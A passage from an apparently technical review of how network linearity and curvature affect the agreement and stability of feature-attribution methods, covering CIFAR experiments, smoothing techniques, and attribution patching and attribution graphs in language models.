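All these training methods change several properties of a network at once. A cleaner test would leave the trained network alone and scale down only its nonlinearity. Let $T_x$ be the tangent at the input $x$, and define

$$f_s(z) = T_x(z) + s\,\big[f(z) - T_x(z)\big]$$

At $s = 1$ this is the original network, and at $s = 0$ it is exactly linear. Its output and gradient at $x$ are the same for every $s$, so the scale and spacing of the coefficients do not change.

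For several methods, part of the answer follows without an experiment. Gradient × (input − baseline), integrated gradients with the usual multiplication, occlusion, Shapley values and LIME without a penalty all give a weighted sum of models the same weighted sum of scores. With a common baseline, they also give identical scores for $T_x$. For any two of these methods, with scores $\phi^A$ and $\phi^B$,

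$$\phi^A(f_s) - \phi^B(f_s) = s\,\big[\phi^A(f) - \phi^B(f)\big]$$

Halving the nonlinearity halves the difference between the scores. With everything else fixed, greater linearity makes these methods agree more, so the weight-decay result cannot hold for them in general.

Rank agreement need not improve at the same pace. For the invented electricity logit at $d = 0.5$, $t = 0.4$ with a zero baseline, gradient × input gives demand a score of 2.0 and the transfer a score of −1.2. Integrated gradients give demand $2 - s$ and the transfer −1.2. The two methods rank the features by magnitude in opposite orders until $s$ falls below 0.8, and then they agree. Reducing the nonlinearity by 10% would not change rank agreement, while reducing it by 25% would make it perfect.

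Running this test on thousands of inputs to a real network would show how much nonlinearity has to be removed before the rankings match. The test requires only the network and its gradients, with no retraining. If agreement rose only near $s = 0$, training for moderately greater linearity would be of little use.

A second experiment would need to test whether training can achieve the same thing. It would train networks on the same data with PEAR, weight decay and both versions of ExpO, at several strengths and for the same length of time. In the original PEAR comparison, networks with $\lambda$ of 0.5 or more had 50 passes through the data, while those with less had 30. Linearity should be measured by $R^2$, to rule out effects of scale, at the points where each attribution method evaluates the network. Methods that return coefficients should be compared only with each other, as should methods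 that return products.

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the weight-decay comparison, although Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) released their code as *pear xai*, with notebooks for reproducing the results. The most informative comparison would be between PEAR and ExpO networks with the same $R^2$ and accuracy. If the explanation methods still agreed better on the PEAR networks, the extra agreement would have to come from something other than linearity, such as more widely spaced coefficients.

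## Does low curvature make explanations stable?

Low curvature should make gradient-based explanations stable, because the gradient then changes little between neighbouring inputs. But Ghorbani and colleagues reported that in ordinary networks, explanations can change greatly while the output barely changes. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*.

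### How to measure stability

The simplest test adds random noise to an input, recomputes the attribution and compares it with the original attribution. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) made this comparison using the Pearson correlation, the mean squared error and the structural similarity index, which compares two images in small windows. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) converts the average change in the explanation under small noise into a score that is 1 for a perfectly stable explanation and approaches 0 for very unstable ones.

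Random noise can miss the directions of greatest curvature, so other tests search a small ball around the input for the largest change in the explanation. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, scale the attributions for the original and perturbed inputs to length 1 and measure the distance between them. This distance is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the attributions, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. They then subtract a multiple of the change in the network's log-probabilities, so that a change in the explanation counts for less if the output changed too.

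A local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed for explanations, divides the change in the attribution $\phi$ by the distance moved:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|\le\delta}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(z)\|}{\|x-z\|}$$

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later version by Bhatt and colleagues that averages over the neighbourhood instead of taking the maximum.

These measures differ in whether they depend on the scale of the output. The invented electricity logit, $4d^2 - 3t$, has a gradient of $(4, -3)$ at $d = 0.5$, $t = 0.4$ and $(3.2, -3)$ at $d = 0.4$, $t = 0.4$. The gradient changes by 0.8 over a distance of 0.1, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 8. The angle between the two gradients is 6.3°, so the distance between them is 0.11 after each is scaled to unit length. Multiplying the logit by ten would raise the ratio to 80 but leave the angle unchanged.

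Some newer measures also take the network's output into account. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes judging the similarity of two inputs partly by their outputs, because the network may treat inputs differently even when they look alike to a person. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses relative output stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the logits.

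The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made explanations more similar under random noise but worsened relative output stability, a measure for which lower is better. For the gradient, it rose from 11.0 to 13.1 on images of clothing and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. This may be because adversarial training keeps the output nearly constant around each input. The measure divides by the change in the logits, so a smaller change gives a larger result even if the explanation is as steady as before.

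Several recent papers use similar words for other properties:

- *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) repeats the same explanation many times and measures how much the features' score distributions overlap. This tests the effect of random sampling in the method, not of moving the input.
- *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls a set of selected features stable if the prediction usually stays the same when more features join the set.
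- Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, hides parts of an image and checks whether the parts that most affect the prediction also most affect the explanation. A linear model's gradient never changes, so a perfectly stable explanation would have no sensitivity to compare.

### How curvature limits the change in the gradient

Suppose the input moves from $x$ to $x + d$ in a straight line. The gradient changes along the way at a rate given by the Hessian $H$ multiplied by $d$, so the total change is

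$$\nabla f(x+d) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+td)\,d\;dt$$

If the norm of the Hessian is at most $H_{\max}$ along the line, then

$$\|\nabla f(x+d) - \nabla f(x)\| \le H_{\max}\,\|d\|$$

If the path is curved, its length replaces $\|d\|$. When only demand changes, the change in the electricity logit's gradient equals this limit. The logit's Hessian norm is 8 everywhere, and a step of 0.1 changes the gradient by 0.8.

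The bound also gives a distance within which two features cannot swap ranks. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the absolute values of their gradient entries. A change of length $c$ in the gradient can alter this difference by at most $\sqrt2\,c$, so the order cannot reverse within a distance of $\Delta/(\sqrt2\,H_{\max})$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 1, so the ranking holds up to a distance of at least 0.088. The features swap after demand falls by 0.125.

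What matters for a ranking is the change relative to the gradient's length. If normalised curvature, the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm, is at most $C$ in the neighbourhood, Srinivas and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x+d) - \nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \le C\|d\|\,e^{C\|d\|}$$

For small steps, the right-hand side is close to $C\|d\|$. A relative change of 0.1 can turn the gradient by at most 5.7°.

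Integrated gradients have a slightly different bound, because the method multiplies an average gradient by the distance from the baseline $b$. Both factors change when the input moves. If the gradient's length is at most $G$ and the Hessian norm at most $H_{\max}$ on all the lines from the baseline to points between $x$ and $x+d$, the scores change by at most

$$\left(G + \tfrac12 H_{\max}\|x-b\|\right)\|d\|$$

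Bhusal and colleagues derive this for a single neuron, and the same argument applies to any smooth network. The term with $G$ remains even if the network is exactly linear. Feature $i$ then has the score $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, which should change when $x_i$ does, because the feature's contribution has changed.

### Three ways to lower the bound

In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues tested weight decay, softplus activations and a direct penalty on the Hessian. A single softplus neuron, $s(w\cdot x)$, shows how the first two work. Its Hessian norm is at most

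$$\frac{\beta}{4}\|w\|^2$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply softplus bends. Weight decay shrinks $w$, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the bend more gradual. With $w = (2,1)$ and $\beta = 10$, the limit is 12.5. Halving the weights reduces it to 3.1, and halving $\beta$ reduces it to 6.25.

The effect of the weights is stronger in deeper networks. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound that adds one term per layer, and the last term contains the squared norm of every weight matrix. In a network with three weight matrices, halving all the weights reduces this term by a factor of 64.

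Lowering $\beta$ does not by itself guarantee lower curvature, because training could compensate by changing the weights. Multiplying a softplus network's first-layer weights by ten and dividing its last-layer weights by ten has the same effect as making $\beta$ ten times larger, if the biases are adjusted too. In the experiments, networks with different values of $\beta$ had similar weight norms, so training did not compensate in this way.

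The third technique adds a loss term proportional to the squared Hessian norm at each training image. It requires softplus activations because the Hessian of a ReLU network's logit is zero wherever it exists.

For ReLU networks, the gradient changes only when the path crosses a boundary between linear regions. Dombrowski and colleagues bound its total change by $\sqrt{k}\,P$, where $k$ is the number of boundaries crossed and $P$ is the product of the weight matrices' norms. But every ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so the gradient's norm is at most $P$, and two gradients can never differ by more than $2P$. Once the path crosses four or more boundaries, their bound is no tighter than $2P$.

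Weight decay lowers both limits, but it can also shrink the gradient by the same factor without changing its direction. So the theory does not show that weight decay makes a ReLU network's explanations more stable in relative terms, and an experiment is needed to test this.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Dombrowski and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and added noise to all 10,000 test images. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the range of pixel values, which moves an image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 if pixels run from 0 to 1. For each explanation, they added up the absolute scores of each pixel's three colour channels and scaled the results to sum to 1 across the image. They then correlated the noisy image's explanation with the original image's. The test therefore ignores changes in the overall size of the scores and in their signs.

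| Method | Ordinary network | All three techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it moves back through the network. LRP passes the predicted class's relevance back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs according to their contributions. The version used here included only positive weights in all layers except the first.

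One method can be more stable than another without describing the network better. Gradient × input uses the same gradient as the first row, but its correlation in the ordinary network is 0.44 rather than 0.32 because it multiplies both gradients by nearly identical pixel values. An attribution that ignored the network and returned each pixel's brightness would be even more stable.

Results for the gradient in individual networks show what each technique contributed:

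| Training | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.0005 | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.005 | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| Softplus with $\beta=10$, no weight decay | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| Softplus with $\beta=1$, no weight decay | 85.6% | 0.61 |
| Softplus with $\beta=10$ and Hessian penalty, no weight decay | 85.7% | 0.73 |
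| Softplus with $\beta=10$, Hessian penalty, weight decay 0.0005 | 88.2% | 0.73 |

Weight decay alone nearly doubled the correlation without reducing accuracy. It must have changed the shape of the function, not just shrunk the logits, because correlation does not depend on scale.

Dombrowski and colleagues report the most benefit from combining all three techniques. In these rows, however, the Hessian penalty with softplus achieved the same stability without weight decay. Adding weight decay increased accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

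The experiment also shows why the Hessian norm alone is a poor guide to stability. A softplus network with $\beta=10$ and a weight decay of 0.005 had an average Hessian norm of 9.5, a correlation of 0.64 and an accuracy of 86.1%. Another, with the same $\beta$, no weight decay and a stronger Hessian penalty, had a similar norm of 8.5 and a similar accuracy of 85.6%, but a correlation of 0.84. The first network had much smaller weights, so its gradients were probably smaller too. Its curvature would then be higher relative to its gradient, and its explanations would change direction more for the same Hessian norm.

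The techniques also helped with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels completely black or white, but softplus and the Hessian penalty made less difference there. This fits the theory, because changing a pixel that much moves the input a long way in a single direction, while the penalty measures curvature only at the training images.

### Low-curvature networks on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and colleagues instead designed their networks to have low normalised curvature everywhere. For a chain of functions of one variable, $f = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$, normalised curvature comes from

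$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{f_i''}{f_i'}\prod_{j<i}f_j'$$

Each layer's curvature contributes to the network's curvature in proportion to the slopes of the layers before it. A similar bound holds for real networks, so training can lower curvature by limiting the curvature and slope of each layer, without computing a Hessian.

For the bends, they use a centred version of softplus:

$$s_0(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1+e^{\beta z}}{2}\right)$$

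Centred softplus returns 0 when its input is 0, whereas ordinary softplus returns $\ln 2/\beta$, an offset that grows as layers are stacked. The centred version approaches ReLU for large $\beta$ and the straight line $z/2$ for small $\beta$, so a layer can become almost linear. The network learns the values of $\beta$, and the training loss penalises large ones. Other changes limit the slopes of the convolutions and batch normalisation.

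On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a standard ResNet-18 had an average normalised curvature of 271. The new design reduced it to 70, and adding a penalty on large gradients reduced it to 25. Accuracy stayed between 77.3% and 77.4%. Training took 1.6 times as long with the design alone and 3.5 times as long with the penalty added.

The stability test added noise of length 0.001 to 0.1 and measured the relative change in the gradient. This change was about ten times smaller in the network with both modifications than in the ordinary network. Normalised curvature had fallen by a similar factor, 11.

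Some of this improvement may not matter for explanations, because Srinivas and colleagues used the gradient of the loss. The length of this gradient varies with the network's confidence even where its direction stays the same, and a change in length alone does not affect the ranking of features. The gradient penalty makes confidence vary more slowly, so it would reduce the measured change even if the gradient's direction changed just as much. Measuring the angle between gradients would show whether the direction also became more stable.

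Most of the design was also unnecessary for this network. The centred softplus alone reduced curvature to 57, but limiting only the convolutions' slopes left it at 359, no lower than in the ordinary network. An earlier method, ordinary softplus with weight decay, also reduced it to 70. All the networks, including the ordinary one, had the same weight decay, so the reduction came from softplus, and the experiment does not show what weight decay contributes.

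### A larger learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that developers can make gradients steadier by raising the learning rate, without changing the network or the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves the weights in steps, and the learning rate sets their size. Large steps overshoot where the loss curves sharply in the weights, so training tends to settle where the loss is flatter. Inputs and weights multiply each other in the first layer, which links flatness in the weights to flatness in the input. Under idealised assumptions, Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that larger learning rates reduce expected curvature in the input.

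They trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class photograph dataset. With a larger learning rate, the average worst-case distance between scaled gradients fell from 0.61 to 0.10, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. If we ignore the small correction for changes in the output, these distances correspond to angles of about 36° and 6°. A penalty on the gradient gave a similar distance, 0.11, but made training about four times slower.

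These worst-case values may be underestimates. The search follows second derivatives, which in a ReLU network come only from the softmax, so it cannot detect nearby jumps in the logits' gradients.

The improvement often does not extend to explanations that use attention weights, which determine how much one part of a transformer's input influences another. A larger learning rate can concentrate these weights on fewer parts, so a small change in the input can shift them further. The stability of some explanations therefore depends on more than curvature with respect to the input.

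### Smoothing the explanation instead of the network

A user who cannot retrain a network can smooth its explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) made predictions with the original ReLU network but computed explanations from a copy that used softplus instead, usually with $\beta$ close to 1. This takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy inputs, typically takes 10 to 50 of each. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single neuron, the two methods give the same result if SmoothGrad uses a particular bell-shaped noise distribution.

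Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, explain SmoothGrad for any network. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise $\xi$ gives the exact gradient of a blurred network:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,f(x+\xi), \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

If the original output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, the blurred gradient changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ reduces this bound to a quarter. The bound holds even for ReLU networks, whose own gradients jump, but it requires an output with a fixed range, such as a probability, which logits generally lack.

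However, the explanation then describes the blurred network instead of the one that made the prediction. In the two-neuron example, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.5$ gave (1.58, 1.15), while the exact gradient is (2, 1). The SmoothGrad values accurately summarize the slopes around the input, but someone debugging the network at that point would get the wrong coefficients.

The softplus copy can differ even more. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the activations of a trained ResNet-50 with smoother ones, the gradients became steady, with a worst-case distance of 0.00, the best result in their comparison. But accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The offsets of ordinary softplus may have contributed, because they accumulate over many layers. Before using such a copy for explanations, one should check that it still makes the same predictions as the original network.

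Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, smooth explanations by learning a mask that keeps the pixels needed to classify a whole batch of noisy copies of an image, with a penalty on the mask's total size. They argue that smaller masks are more stable but less accurate. Their proof supports only the claim about stability. For accuracy, they cite an upper limit on the loss that grows with the mask, which doesn't show that smaller masks are less accurate. The trade-off is still clear in the extreme case, since an empty mask is the same for every image and identifies nothing.

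Bhusal and colleagues train networks adversarially while blurring the output of an early layer and adding the result back to the original output. On the clothing images, this reduced the gradient's relative output stability score from 13.1 to 11.8, still worse than the 11.0 of ordinary training. In a study with 65 students, explanations from these networks received the highest ratings for both sufficiency and trust. But the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 80.8%, compared with 90.9% for ordinary networks.

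### Why weight decay can help stability but not agreement

Weight decay made the gradient more stable on CIFAR-10, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it barely improved agreement between explanation methods. These results are compatible because the tests compare different things over different distances.

A stability test compares one method's explanations of nearby inputs, so the gradient would score 1 on a perfectly linear network. The maximum is lower for average agreement over all pairs of methods, because some pairs compare coefficients with coefficients multiplied by inputs.

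The distances also differ. The CIFAR-10 noise moved an image by about 1.4. A uniformly mid-grey image is about 28 from a black one, so integrated gradients with a black baseline depend on the network over a line about 20 times as long. Weight decay could straighten the network enough to steady the gradient over the shorter distance but still leave large changes over the longer one. Schwarzschild and colleagues used tables with six or seven features, so their distances were not the same, but their methods also combined local gradients with points much farther away.

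Rankings can also fail to show an improvement. If we reduce the nonlinearity of the electricity logit by 15%, its gradient changes 15% less when demand changes. This makes the gradient more stable but doesn't improve rank agreement, because gradient × input and integrated gradients rank the features in opposite orders until the reduction exceeds 20%. A Pearson correlation, like the one in the CIFAR-10 experiment, can reflect such small changes.

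Weight decay may also have affected the two sets of networks differently. On CIFAR-10, it changed the shape of the convolutional networks' output functions enough to raise a measure that doesn't depend on scale. In the experiments on tabular data, part of the apparent gain in linearity may have come only from smaller logits. Computing the noise correlation for Schwarzschild and colleagues' networks would show whether weight decay made their explanations more stable without changing agreement, or had little effect on either.

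## Language models: a linear formula at one input is not linearity around it

Large language models are a harder case for the linearity hypothesis than the networks discussed so far, because no prompt lies in a region where the gradient is constant. Researchers can still write a linear formula that reproduces a model's output for one prompt almost perfectly, but even a formula that is exact at that prompt can predict badly how the output changes when the prompt changes.

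### Why transformers have no linear regions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into an embedding vector. Most language models are transformers, whose layers repeatedly update these vectors and finally produce a logit for every possible next token. Three of their operations are curved:

- **Attention** lets a token collect information from itself and earlier tokens. It takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, and a softmax sets the weights. The weights and the vectors both depend on the embeddings, so attention multiplies one function of the input by another.
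- **Normalisation** divides a vector by a measure of its own size.
- **Smooth activations** take the place of ReLU. One example is Swish, $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x)$, where $\text{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Many models also multiply the activation's output by a second signal, which makes it a gate.

Switching back to ReLU would not create linear regions, because attention and normalisation would still be curved.

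### Freezing the curved parts

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, starts from the observation that each of these operations has the form $A(x)\,x$, a linear map whose coefficients depend on the input. The method first runs the model on a prompt and records the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the gates. It then treats these values as constants, so that only the remaining $x$ in each operation can vary. What is left is a chain of linear maps, and its derivatives give one matrix $J_i^+$ for each token's embedding $x_i$. The model's final vector $y$, from which it computes the logits, is then

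$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i$$

Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, after the software command that stops gradients from flowing through the frozen parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072. The formula has no added constant because the linear layers in these models have none.

Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters, and a few others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. In double-precision arithmetic, the formula reproduced the output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. An earlier version of the paper, under a different title, reported an error of about one in a million, roughly the limit of single precision. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, did not come close to reproducing the output.

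Golden describes the models as "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear. The matrices are accurate only for the prompt that produced them, and Golden expects them to be extremely different even for nearby inputs.

### The frozen slope is not the derivative

A single Swish activation shows the problem. At $x = 1$ the sigmoid is 0.731, so the frozen formula is $0.731x$. But the sigmoid itself rises with $x$, which makes the true derivative larger:

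$$\text{sigmoid}(1) + 1\cdot\text{sigmoid}(1)\,(1-\text{sigmoid}(1)) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928$$

| Input | True value | Tangent at 1 | Frozen formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.5 | 1.226 | 1.195 | 1.097 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.197 | 0 |

At $x = 1.5$, the frozen formula's error is about four times the tangent's. At $x = 1.01$, it is about 130 times as large, because the tangent's error shrinks with the square of the distance from $x = 1$, while the frozen formula's error shrinks only in proportion to that distance. The frozen formula is therefore not a first-order approximation. It is the straight line from the origin through the point at $x = 1$, so it is exact at 0. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline would use the same slope for this activation.

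Normalisation can make the two kinds of slope differ even more. Suppose a logit is $x_1/r$, where $r = \sqrt{(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}$. At (3, 4), $r$ is 3.54 and the logit is 0.85. With $r$ frozen, the first feature scores 0.85 and the second scores 0. Gradient × input gives 0.54 and −0.54, because raising $x_2$ increases $r$ and lowers the logit. These scores always sum to zero, because scaling both features by the same positive factor leaves the logit unchanged. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) freezes the denominator to avoid this "relevance collapse". The frozen scores add up to the logit, but they don't show that changing $x_2$ would alter it.

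An exact match with the output doesn't single out one formula, either. For any non-zero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ turns $x$ into $y$, whatever function produced $y$. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because they come from the model's own weights, but building them still involves choices. Take the product $x_1x_2$, a simple stand-in for a gate multiplying a signal, at (2, 3):

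| Treatment | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze $x_1$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeze $x_2$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Halve the gradient of the product | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient × input, nothing frozen | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Golden freezes the gate, while Jafari and colleagues use the half-and-half rule. Both methods give linear formulas that reproduce the output exactly, but the two formulas can rank the features differently for the same model and prompt.

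### Attribution patching

It matters how well a linear estimate predicts the effect of a realistic change to a prompt, because replacing one word with another moves the input by a finite distance. Methods such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also evaluate points between the embeddings in the model's fixed vocabulary. Golden nevertheless sees no obvious need to study the neighbourhood of a prompt, because real prompts never use those points.

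Researchers have tested this mostly inside models, using pairs of prompts. One prompt might be "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The other swaps the two names. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt but replaces the activation of a single component, such as an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer), with its value from the other prompt. It then measures the change in some score $M$, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

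Each component needs its own run, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates all the effects from one set of gradients. If patching changes the activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$, the true effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Apart from the sign, activation patching is occlusion applied to an internal activation, with the activation from the other prompt as the baseline, and attribution patching is gradient × (input − baseline). The difference between them is the tangent gap for the step $\delta$, so comparing them both tests whether the two methods agree and measures linearity. However, the scores are for components inside the model rather than words in the prompt.

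In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between the two sets of scores, and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the true effects. For one connection that the paper examined closely, the effect levelled off partway between the two activations, so the initial slope overstated the total effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of true effects:

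| Task | Models tested | Error of attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 5 | 15–22% |
| Continuing with a larger number | 4 | 7–44% |
| Completing a fact | 5 | 42–69% |

The tasks are not directly comparable. In the names task, the second prompt was another sensible sentence, but in the other two Zhang and Wang replaced one token with a random one, which may have pushed the model further from its normal operation.

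If curvature causes the errors, adding the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ should reduce them. In GPT-2 on the name task, adding this term lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the step into five parts and correcting each one lowered the error to 3%. In Pythia-410M on the same task, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the step was too long for a second-order approximation.

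The results for facts are harder to explain. In Pythia-410M, the five-part correction reduced the error only from 69% to 64%, and integrated gradients along the same path also left an error of 64%. By completeness, exact integrated gradients would equal the true effect, so either the score bends very sharply somewhere along the path, or the gradients and the patching runs didn't measure quite the same change. Until someone rules out the second possibility, it isn't safe to attribute the whole 69% to curvature.

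### Where the linear estimate fails

*AtP* (2024) describes one well-understood kind of failure, in which gradients are a poor guide because attention is saturated, meaning that almost all the weight is on one token. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.99 and a patch lowers its score before the softmax by 6. The slope there is 0.99 × 0.01, so the linear estimate of the new weight is 0.93, but the true weight is 0.20. The paper's remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. It also describes important components whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so that a small error in either effect can hide them.

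Most of the curvature arises after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network differed from that of the neuron's activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. One therefore cannot use a component's activation function to judge how linear its effect is.

They also propose a reliability score, $|\delta^\top H\delta|/(2|\hat\Delta|)$, a form of normalised curvature along the patch. Across 3,600 components in Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the relative error. This is direct evidence from a language model that two methods agree less where curvature is higher. For this pair, though, Taylor's theorem already guarantees such a link for small enough steps, so the result mainly shows that the link still holds, though more weakly, at the step sizes researchers use.

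The ranking can be mostly right even when the scores have large errors. For facts in Gemma-2-2B, the error was 52%, yet the rankings of attention heads had a Kendall correlation of 0.72, which means that about 86% of pairs were in the same order. Individual heads can still be ranked far from their true position. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

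A few components may cause most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports an example with GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many errors on the same prompt had the same sign, and a component's error tended to recur on other prompts for the same task. Corrections learned from a few exact measurements reduced the error of average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%. An average measure of linearity could therefore be misleading, because most components may behave almost linearly while a handful do not.

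The accuracy of the linear estimate also varies by model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both kinds of patching to models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the estimates and the true effects was 0.09 and not statistically significant. For changes to direction words, the sign was wrong.

### Better agreement without a more linear model

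Jafari and colleagues improved the estimates with a method called relevance patching. It keeps the formula of attribution patching but computes the gradients with attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each activation function frozen, much as Golden does. On 100 name prompts, they correlated the estimates from both methods with the results of activation patching. For the outputs of the feedforward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

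The Swish example suggests why slopes that are wrong at the input can predict better than correct ones. The frozen line was worse than the tangent for a step from 1 to 1.5 but exact for a step from 1 to 0. A patch is often a long step, and an average slope can predict the change over a long step better than the slope at its start.

Altering gradients doesn't always help. GIM, another method that changes how gradients pass through softmax and normalisation, was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of the 13 comparisons by Zhang and Wang, although they scored whole attention heads and GIM was designed to identify connections between components. The relevance-patching result still matters for the agreement claim, because the correlation rose from almost 0 to nearly 1 while the model, and therefore its curvature, stayed the same.

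### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs use frozen components to trace how a model arrives at a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) first trains a replacement for the model's feedforward layers. The replacement is made of features, most of which are inactive on any given token. People can often interpret these features, such as one that promotes words beginning with a certain letter. In an 18-layer model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, which it answered with more than 80% confidence.

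For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators, and add error terms so that every activation matches the original model's. This local version reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. Its connections are linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An earlier feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The arrows of the graph represent these contributions. Pruning the graph typically removes about 90% of its nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

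The match is exact partly by construction, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the local version may use different mechanisms from the original, and they compare it to a Taylor approximation that diverges away from its starting point. Unlike a Taylor approximation, though, the local version generally has the wrong slope even at the starting point, because freezing attention changes the slope. Since the mechanisms may differ, they perturb features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. They describe the results as generally "qualitatively consistent", with some deviations.

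In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes an invented acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the graph gives the word "National" very little influence. They suspect that the word mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph holds fixed and so does not explain. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the graphs to explain the attention weights too, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

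Freezing the attention weights removes more of the effect of some interventions than of others. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that patching a model's whole internal state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights stayed fixed. But much of the unintended effect of an intervention trained to change the output ran through the attention weights. A model with frozen attention can therefore approximate the effects of ordinary differences between prompts well, but approximate the effects of changes found by an optimiser poorly.

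### How linear models are around real prompts

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report approximately linear behaviour in language models, but they measure different things, and none of the measurements applies directly to attributions.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers tend to undo part of what the previous layer added. The strength of this correction varied approximately linearly with the strength of the earlier layer's contribution. But this result covers only one kind of change and one pair of adjacent layers at a time. An explanation of a next-token prediction depends on dozens of layers, and small departures from linearity can build up across them.

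*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compares the Jacobians of the same layer at 50 different inputs to Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle ones, at around 0.5 for prompts on the same subject. The similarity was high enough that matrices computed only once could steer the model's behaviour.

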